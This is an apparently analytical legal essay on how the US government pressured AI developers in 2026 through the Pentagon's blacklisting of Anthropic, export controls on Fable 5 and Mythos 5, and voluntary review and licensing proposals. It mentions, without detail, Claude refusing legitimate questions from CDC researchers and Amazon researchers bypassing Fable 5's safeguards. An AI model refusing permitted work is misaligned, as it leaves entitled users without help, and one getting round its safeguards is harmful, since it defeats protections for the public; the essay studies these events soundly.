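Some demands are hard to classify even when the official's motive is clear. Suppose an official presses a developer to make its model refuse questions about dangerous viruses. The official wants to prevent an attack, but the developer can comply only by making the model withhold information. A court could treat the demand as an attempt to disable a dangerous function or as censorship, like having a book removed from a shelf.

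## Government contracts as leverage: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A government agency can ask for almost anything in what it buys. If it wants trucks with locking fuel caps, it puts that in the order, and a manufacturer that refuses loses the sale. The purchase becomes leverage when the agency also tries to control what the manufacturer does for other customers, or penalizes a refusal beyond the lost sale. In February 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked the AI developer Anthropic to accept a contract term. When Anthropic refused, the department tried to stop every defense contractor from doing business with the company.

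### Two limits on Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon used the model.

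In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department told Anthropic to replace all its limits with permission for "all lawful uses". The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in every department contract to buy AI. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

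Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since a product that endangers the military would not also be essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

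### From a lost sale to a blacklist

President Trump announced the first penalty at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline had passed. Three more measures followed within a week:

| Measure | What it covered | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, February 27 | All federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | Held unlawful in California |
| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Defense contractors may do no business of any kind with Anthropic | Held unlawful in California |
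| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, March 3 | Anthropic may not supply the department's national security computer systems | Struck down in California |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, March 3 | The department may exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic estimated that the wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, much more than it would lose from the contract alone. For example, a supplier that values its restrictions at $500 million will give up a $200 million contract to keep them. But if refusing also brings a 30 percent chance of losing $3 billion in other business, the expected cost of refusal rises to $1.1 billion, and the supplier should give in. Anthropic still refused, perhaps because it expected to win in court or because it valued its restrictions more highly than the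 supplier in this example does.

The measures immediately affected other companies. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, even though that work was unrelated to weapons.

The government later described the restrictions much more narrowly. According to the law firm summary *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that defense contractors could still use Claude for other customers. They could even use it to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. But contractors had to decide what to do before they heard this, and Hegseth never withdrew his post. The Pentagon could also have enforced the post quietly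 by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two places. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that, under the 2018 law behind the section 4713 designation, challenges to the designation go to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other three measures before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

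Judge Lin temporarily blocked them on March 26. She wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

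Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In her final ruling on August 27, Lin held that this means covert acts, not a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The department first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but dropped this claim when Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The department also failed to explain, as the statute requires, why milder measures would not work, and it violated due process by acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond.

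She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The department had not treated Anthropic's limits as a security risk in the two years they had been in place. In the memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, a day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

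The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority therefore held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. It was enough that the way Anthropic trains Claude could limit what the department can do with it. The court agreed that the department had skipped required steps before the designation, but thought that following them would not have changed the result.

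According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had considered much the same evidence and found it weak. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought section 4713 required malicious intent too.

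The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. Their findings on motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is plausible for a decision to keep Claude out of the department's own contracts, but it does little to explain why the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

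On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not ruled by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

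Until the court decides, the designation remains in force. The department has asked contractors to certify that they are not using Anthropic's products, but Mondaq notes that they need not remove anything unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing. (The export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 came from a different power, which the next section covers.)

### Who decides how the military uses AI?

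The department mainly argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits, but only if the department called the company in real time to ask. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance* reports that the department also regarded the limits as unnecessary because military policy or legislation already covered both uses.

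The military's need for reliable tools also supports the department's position. If troops depend on a model, a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave this too little weight. He says a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military relies on.

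These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but weaker reasons to stop a defense contractor from using Claude in its civilian business. Anthropic was in effect using a contract to impose limits that the law did not clearly impose, much as a regulator might, and a customer may refuse such terms. Michael's account of the dispute has also broadened. In November he told CNBC that Anthropic would not let the department use its software for weapons development or battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court record from early 2026 shows only two remaining limits, and neither is that broad.

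OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Canadian Lawyer reports that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the department's terms. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. Both accounts may be true, because the wording OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes and ties much of its protection to existing law and department policy. It is therefore unclear how much the limits add to rules the department already had to follow. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo.

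If OpenAI's limits are as firm as it says, the department accepted roughly the same limits from OpenAI that it punished Anthropic for demanding. That would support Lin's view of the motive. But the department may have cared more about who interprets the limits than about what they prohibit. OpenAI has said that companies like it should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone".

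### What the government can require in return for money

The limits on grants in *Dole* and *NFIB* protect states, while companies, universities and charities rely on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Under that doctrine, the government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even where it may refuse the benefit altogether.

In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that cut off most federal money to an entire university if any part of it gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. Congress passed the law in response to law schools that had restricted military recruiters because the military excluded openly gay people. The Court reasoned that Congress could have ordered the schools to admit recruiters, so it could also make admitting them a condition of funding. The schools remained free to criticize the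 military.

The government lost in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad on the conditions that they not spend the money on promoting prostitution and that they adopt a policy opposing it. The groups challenged only the second condition, and the Supreme Court struck it down six to two. The Court held that the government may decide what its program pays for but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program. The majority admitted that the line between the two is not always clear. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the government may reasonably choose partners who share its aims.

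The Trump administration's dispute with Harvard tested that line in 2025. In April the administration demanded changes to the university's governance, hiring and admissions, along with an outside audit of the range of views among its students and staff, which it presented mainly as a response to antisemitism. Harvard refused, and within hours the government froze about $2.2 billion in research grants, much of it for medical research unrelated to the demands. In September Judge Allison Burroughs held that the government had retaliated against Harvard for its speech, imposed unconstitutional conditions, and skipped the steps that civil rights law requires before a funding cutoff. The government appealed to the First Circuit in December 2025.

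Under *AOSI*, the department could legally ask for a version of Claude that it may use for all lawful purposes, because that term defines what it is buying. It can also bar contractors from building Claude into weapons they sell to the department, if a statute allows it. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" covered far more than the department's purchases, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban.

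The department could cite *FAIR* because the Defense Production Act could perhaps have let it order an unrestricted Claude directly, but it never used the Act. *FAIR* also let the law schools keep criticizing the military while they took its money, whereas Anthropic's criticism was part of the stated reason for its designation.

The government has more freedom to respond to a supplier's speech than to a citizen's. Since a 1996 case about a trash hauler who criticized the county officials he worked for, courts have weighed a contractor's right to speak against the government's needs as a customer. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because a customer has no power to forbid other companies from dealing with its supplier. She added that Anthropic would win even under that test.

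The distinction is harder to apply when a developer sells the same model to everyone. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance that December. The rules cover only what the government buys, which makes them legally safer under *AOSI*, and a developer can offer a separate government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But a developer that finds a separate version too expensive may change the model for all its customers, in which case the government would influence what private users read without ordering it.

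### When the customer wants fewer safeguards

The first section described federal contracts as a possible way to obtain AI safety measures, but here the government used them to get a developer to drop restrictions. Hegseth changed the government's standard terms by memo, without a vote in Congress. A later secretary could just as easily require safety tests in every AI contract, and the next could remove that requirement.

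The Pentagon has good reason to insist that a model work reliably, because its own troops suffer if the model fails, but less reason to protect people outside the contract, such as Americans whose data it might analyze. Because developers compete for its contracts, the Pentagon can also turn to others when one refuses to drop a limit, so the developers with the strictest limits are the most likely to lose the work.

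The D.C. Circuit's ruling adds to this pressure. If a developer's training choices can make it a supply chain risk, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests could count against the developer. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* observes that the government might now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A developer can limit the effect on its other models by selling the military a separate version, but it still has less reason to put safeguards in that version.

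Contracts may also be too small to influence the largest developers. Anthropic gave up a $200 million agreement, and in November 2026 it went public at almost $2 trillion. A developer that disliked a safety requirement could refuse a contract of that size, unless the government adopted LawAI's idea of barring its contractors from dealing with such a developer. Hegseth's ban is a poor test of that idea, because it had no statute behind it and came with open hostility to the company's views. Still, a ban used to enforce safety requirements would need clear statutory authority and a much closer connection to what the government buys.

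Congress could write safety terms into procurement law so that neither the Pentagon nor a supplier could bargain them away. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

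## Voluntary model review backed by export controls: the United States in 2026

Export controls can put more pressure on a frontier developer than the loss of a Pentagon contract, because the developer can't easily give up every foreign customer and employee. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that made government review of such models voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October a senior Pentagon official endorsed using export controls against other developers that do not cooperate.

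### What the order asks of developers

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, is mainly about cybersecurity. Advanced models can find flaws in software that human experts have missed, which helps both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it. Section 3 of the order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to respond to this. They had to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, so that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) could decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

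1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. choose those partners together with the government, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait much longer. If the partners then had the model to themselves for another month, the developer would go about 60 days without ordinary sales, a significant loss when a rival may release a better model within months.

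The government had reviewed models before the order, under agreements that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, test major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for public reporting. The order brought in the NSA and let the government help choose a model's first users.

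No developer has to take part, and Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer stays out, if the test covers too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A developer that joins may face more probing questions about its training data and model design.

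In return, the order offered confidentiality and closer work with the security agencies, but no payment and no protection from lawsuits. The benefit b in the earlier inequality was therefore small, and the order itself contained no threat.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model, which the company considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few approved partners, for defending their systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

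Some of what followed is on the record, but some comes only from press reports or from one side of the dispute:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells officials about the bypass | Press reports |
| By June 12 | Officials ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and it refuses | A press report, and a Pentagon official's account in October |
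| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | A Commerce Department letter requires a license for foreign access to both models | Anthropic's statement, which a US official confirmed |
| June 12 | Anthropic disables both models for all users | Anthropic's statement |
| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | A second letter |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request | OpenAI's statement |
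| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | Statements by Anthropic and the Commerce Secretary |
| August | Agencies finish the review framework | Press reports; the government has not published the framework |

Anthropic disabled the models for Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The hours before the letter are the least clear part of the episode. Page (2026), in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, wrote only that Jassy had reportedly given the warning. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reported that Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who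 had also been involved in the supply chain dispute, later said on the record that Anthropic had refused to pull the model back and that the controls followed within two hours.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had given their evidence only verbally. Neither side has published its messages from those days. The government's haste is easier to defend if Anthropic had time to examine the evidence and still refused. But if Anthropic had two hours and a verbal description, it could hardly have checked whether the concern was serious.

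### Why access inside the country can count as an export

The Commerce Department keeps a public list of items that need an export license, but it can also impose the requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Nvidia. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, and it takes effect without public notice or comment. The company may apply for a license, which the department may refuse or grant with conditions. A person who willfully exports without a required license risks up to 20 years in prison, so a company can't safely ignore the letter while challenging it in court.

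Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas shows a visiting colleague from India the design of a controlled laser, she may need the same license as if she had mailed the design to India, because he can take the knowledge home. The rule generally does not apply to permanent residents. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire said the Biden administration usually exempted emerging technologies from the rule out of concern for American businesses.

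The letter to Anthropic applied the same idea to a model. Anthropic needed a license before it gave any foreign person access to the model, whether a customer in Canada, a student in Ohio or an engineer in its own office.

Export controls may not cover the use of a hosted model. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but never receives the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Similarly, the visitor in the laser example would only be using the laser, which would not teach him how to build one. Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and it still has those opinions on its website. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, describes the department's new position as novel.

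One of Commerce's two legal grounds was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But "technology" in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't identify that item. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 had covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

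The other ground is a regulation against exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq accepts that Fable 5's reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person, including people from allied countries.

The government could argue instead that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites research that finds this is true of some exchanges. For example, instructions for making a restricted weapon part might need a license, while a summary of a novel would not. This argument supports controlling particular answers more than it supports banning all access.

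Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill's supporters apparently think the department lacks this power, although a pending bill is weak evidence of what existing law means.

### Why no court has ruled on the letter

The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the main federal statute on judicial review. A company challenging an export control therefore generally has to show that the department exceeded its powers under the statute or violated the Constitution, whereas it could challenge most agencies' decisions by arguing that they were arbitrary or ignored important evidence.

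One customer, the California legal software company Legion, sued on June 23 because some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It asked the court to set the directive aside (NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had asked what would stop the government from doing the same to another company, such as OpenAI, and the lawsuit ended without settling that question (Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*).

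Anthropic did not sue over the letter, although it was already fighting the government in two other courts. It thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. Bove noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the sale. A lawsuit would probably also have taken longer than the 18 days of negotiation.

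The order's disclaimer would not have helped Anthropic in court, because it covers only section 3 of the order and the letter rested on export law. The order also preserves agencies' powers under other laws and creates no rights that a company can enforce. The letter is still hard to reconcile with the disclaimer as policy. Anthropic needed the government's permission to offer its model to non-Americans, and because it could not tell which users were American, it needed permission to offer the model at all.

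A free speech claim like the one the Cato Institute has suggested was also possible, but it would have raised the unsettled questions about coercion and protected speech covered in the section on informal threats.

### Was the threat to security serious enough?

The administration acted because it feared that hostile actors could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Those safeguards separated the public version from Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. In the first hours after a warning, officials may be unable to tell a narrow bypass from one that unlocks everything. A mistaken shutdown deprives the developer and its customers of the model for some weeks, while a mistaken delay could let criminals attack hospitals or power companies. That is a good reason to act first and investigate afterwards, as long as the investigation is quick.

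A senior official also complained that Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). The official was anonymous, so it's hard to know how widely the administration shared this view.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to such techniques. It argued that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce the results in Amazon's report. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that American export controls cannot stop people from using.

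Anthropic ran these tests on its own product and had a strong interest in the result. The company also says that researchers at Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The government has not published the evidence behind the letter, so outsiders can't compare the two sides' findings. Even if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, officials had reason to treat Fable 5 differently, because a more complete bypass of its safeguards would have exposed much greater abilities than the weaker models have.

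An export control is also an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard. An American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. It protected the public from both because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones and so suspended access for everyone. That may change, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If a developer installs them, the next letter could leave a flawed model available to every American. It would also cost the developer less, which would weaken the threat.

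As a side effect, the letter kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using Mythos 5 until June 26. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals. Homeland Security Newswire cites a press report that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the June order after the industry objected. A presidential memorandum of June 5 took the milder approach of offering AI companies help with vetting their staff.

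Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants Congress to create a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Michael, who is suspicious of such requests, told an interviewer that some companies ask the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals don't do it first. But that may be a good reason for a rule that makes every developer wait, since one that delays a dangerous model alone can lose its customers to a rival that releases one.

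### What Anthropic agreed to

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments. Anthropic listed four on June 30:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them.
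- It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and supply "a significant compute allocation", which means computing power.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

It also promised to join the clearinghouse that the June order created, where companies and agencies share software flaws found by AI and coordinate repairs. In July the White House confirmed that it would set up the group, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

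The most concrete change was a new filter on Fable 5. Anthropic says the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic maintains that attackers could get everything the technique gave them from weaker models. If so, the filter disrupts programmers' work for only a small gain in safety.

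Much of the rest built on what Anthropic was already doing. It had worked with the government on testing for almost two years, and officials had spent weeks examining Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The company describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals but does not say which are which. It did not publicly promise to withdraw a model when officials ask, which is reportedly what they originally wanted. The commitments also do not specify the length of the early access, the amount of computing power or a penalty for breaking them.

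This bargain avoids one weakness of the merger and drug cases, where the regulator lost much of its leverage once it had granted approval. Commerce can send Anthropic another letter at any time, so the company still has a reason to keep promises that no court could enforce. The same power lets officials make new demands after Anthropic has met the old ones.

### From one letter to a standing threat

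In September the White House sought commitments from the wider industry. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which Duball identifies as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called its standards "morally binding".

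The government had other ways to pressure the same companies. The day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun weeks earlier, so a company deciding whether to sign might already have known about it. The FTC can also sue companies that deceive consumers. This could give the accord some legal force, since a developer that advertised an outside audit but never hired an auditor might be sued.

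On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. The task force adopted a charter at its first meeting on October 15 (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It put Michael in charge of incident reporting and FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson in charge of law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Ferguson therefore helps lead a task force that seeks the developers' cooperation while the agency he runs is investigating them.

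Michael made the threat explicit in an interview with The Information, published on October 19. A White House official had already named export controls as a possible penalty, and Michael agreed that they were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He cited past limits on encryption exports and said the speed of the Anthropic controls proved that the government would act. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* summarized his position as a vow to use a range of executive powers against uncooperative companies.

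He did not need to define cooperation precisely, because a developer that doesn't know which refusal would bring a letter has a reason to agree to more than officials could specifically justify. The encryption precedent can both help and hurt the government's case, since the export limits on encryption led to the free speech ruling in *Junger v. Daley*.

Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter calls for examining whether the law should require developers to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force had 120 days to report to Trump, which would put the deadline around mid-February 2027. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

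On December 3, administration officials and the six companies set dates for carrying out the accord, as listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for checking that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways |
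| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders should be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, much as they could check whether OpenAI's nonprofit had appointed its extra director. The minimum standards will be harder to judge unless the companies publish them. The auditor also works for the company it audits, and the accord gives the government no stated right to see the results.

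### How much the threat obtained

Apart from Anthropic's commitments, the government's clearest gain may be OpenAI's decision to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI showed the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. This came two weeks after Commerce had shown what could happen to a developer that refused. OpenAI called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

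Suppose a limited release would cost a developer $60 million in delayed sales, and a worldwide license requirement would cost it $800 million. Before June 12, the developer might have put the chance of such a requirement at 3 percent, because the government had never done anything like it. Refusing a limited release would then have had an expected cost of $24 million, so the developer would have refused. If the Fable 5 letter raised its estimate to 15 percent, the expected cost would rise to $120 million, and the developer would accept. Mondaq's *License To Model* puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the framework, for much the same reason.

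But OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Limited first releases were already common for models with strong hacking abilities, and Anthropic had restricted an earlier version of Mythos to selected partners in April, before the order or the letter. The June order had also requested this kind of release. A company may comply with an official request because it thinks the request is sensible, and OpenAI has given no public sign that it felt threatened.

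Carrying out the threat for long would also do damage at home. Fable 5's users included American companies and people who defend computer systems, and those defenders also lost Mythos 5. Commerce restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies after two weeks, before settling the dispute over Fable 5. A developer might conclude that the government would keep a useful model offline for weeks but not for a year, which lowers L in the developer's calculation.

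Secrecy makes the rest very hard to judge. The NSA's test is classified, so nobody outside the process knows how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. Without access to the framework, outsiders can't tell what a developer has to do once its model qualifies. They also don't know how many models the government has reviewed, whether a review has led a developer to fix anything, or whether officials have asked for changes unrelated to security.

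Some of this secrecy is justified. Publishing a test could show attackers which models to steal or help developers train models to pass it, and publishing details of a bypass before it is fixed would be dangerous. But the government could publish how many models it has reviewed, how long each review took and how often it asked for a delay without revealing how the tests work.

Outsiders have particular reason to want this information because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic claims that a rival's model could do what worried officials about Fable 5, but no public letter restricted that rival. The government may have had a good technical reason for the difference, or it may have treated Anthropic more harshly because it was a critic. A published threshold would let outsiders check whether the government applied the same standard to both companies.

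The testers' independence is also in question. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If the report is right, officials who bargain with developers could influence findings on whether a model is dangerous. Developers would then have less reason to trust an unfavorable result, and the public would have less reason to believe a finding that a model is safe.

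Commerce could act more openly under existing rules. Mondaq suggests that the department could publish a control in a temporary category of the export regulations, with technical thresholds for the models it covers. Every developer would then know in advance which models need a license. The department would still have to show that the law lets it control access to a hosted model.

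## How these tools could work in a frontier AI license

No US law requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier AI model. In 2026 senior officials in the Trump administration considered a mandatory license modeled on drug approval (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The main proposals in Congress would instead make developers publish safety plans, hire auditors or keep an off switch, and would let the government stop a model only in an emergency, if at all.

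### What the current proposals would allow

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Under the draft, a federal testing center would license outside auditors to judge developers' safety work. Bullock points out that the center could penalize a developer for not hiring an auditor, but that the draft does not make clear what happens if the auditor finds the safeguards inadequate.

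The sponsors developed the draft's rules on frontier models into a separate bill, which they introduced in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids large developers from building or running a frontier model without registering. To register, a developer only has to pay a fee and file a form about its owners, offices and contacts, even though the requirement sounds like a license. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. Outside assessors would recommend safety improvements, but the bill does not clearly require developers to adopt them.

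The bill's main power is an emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

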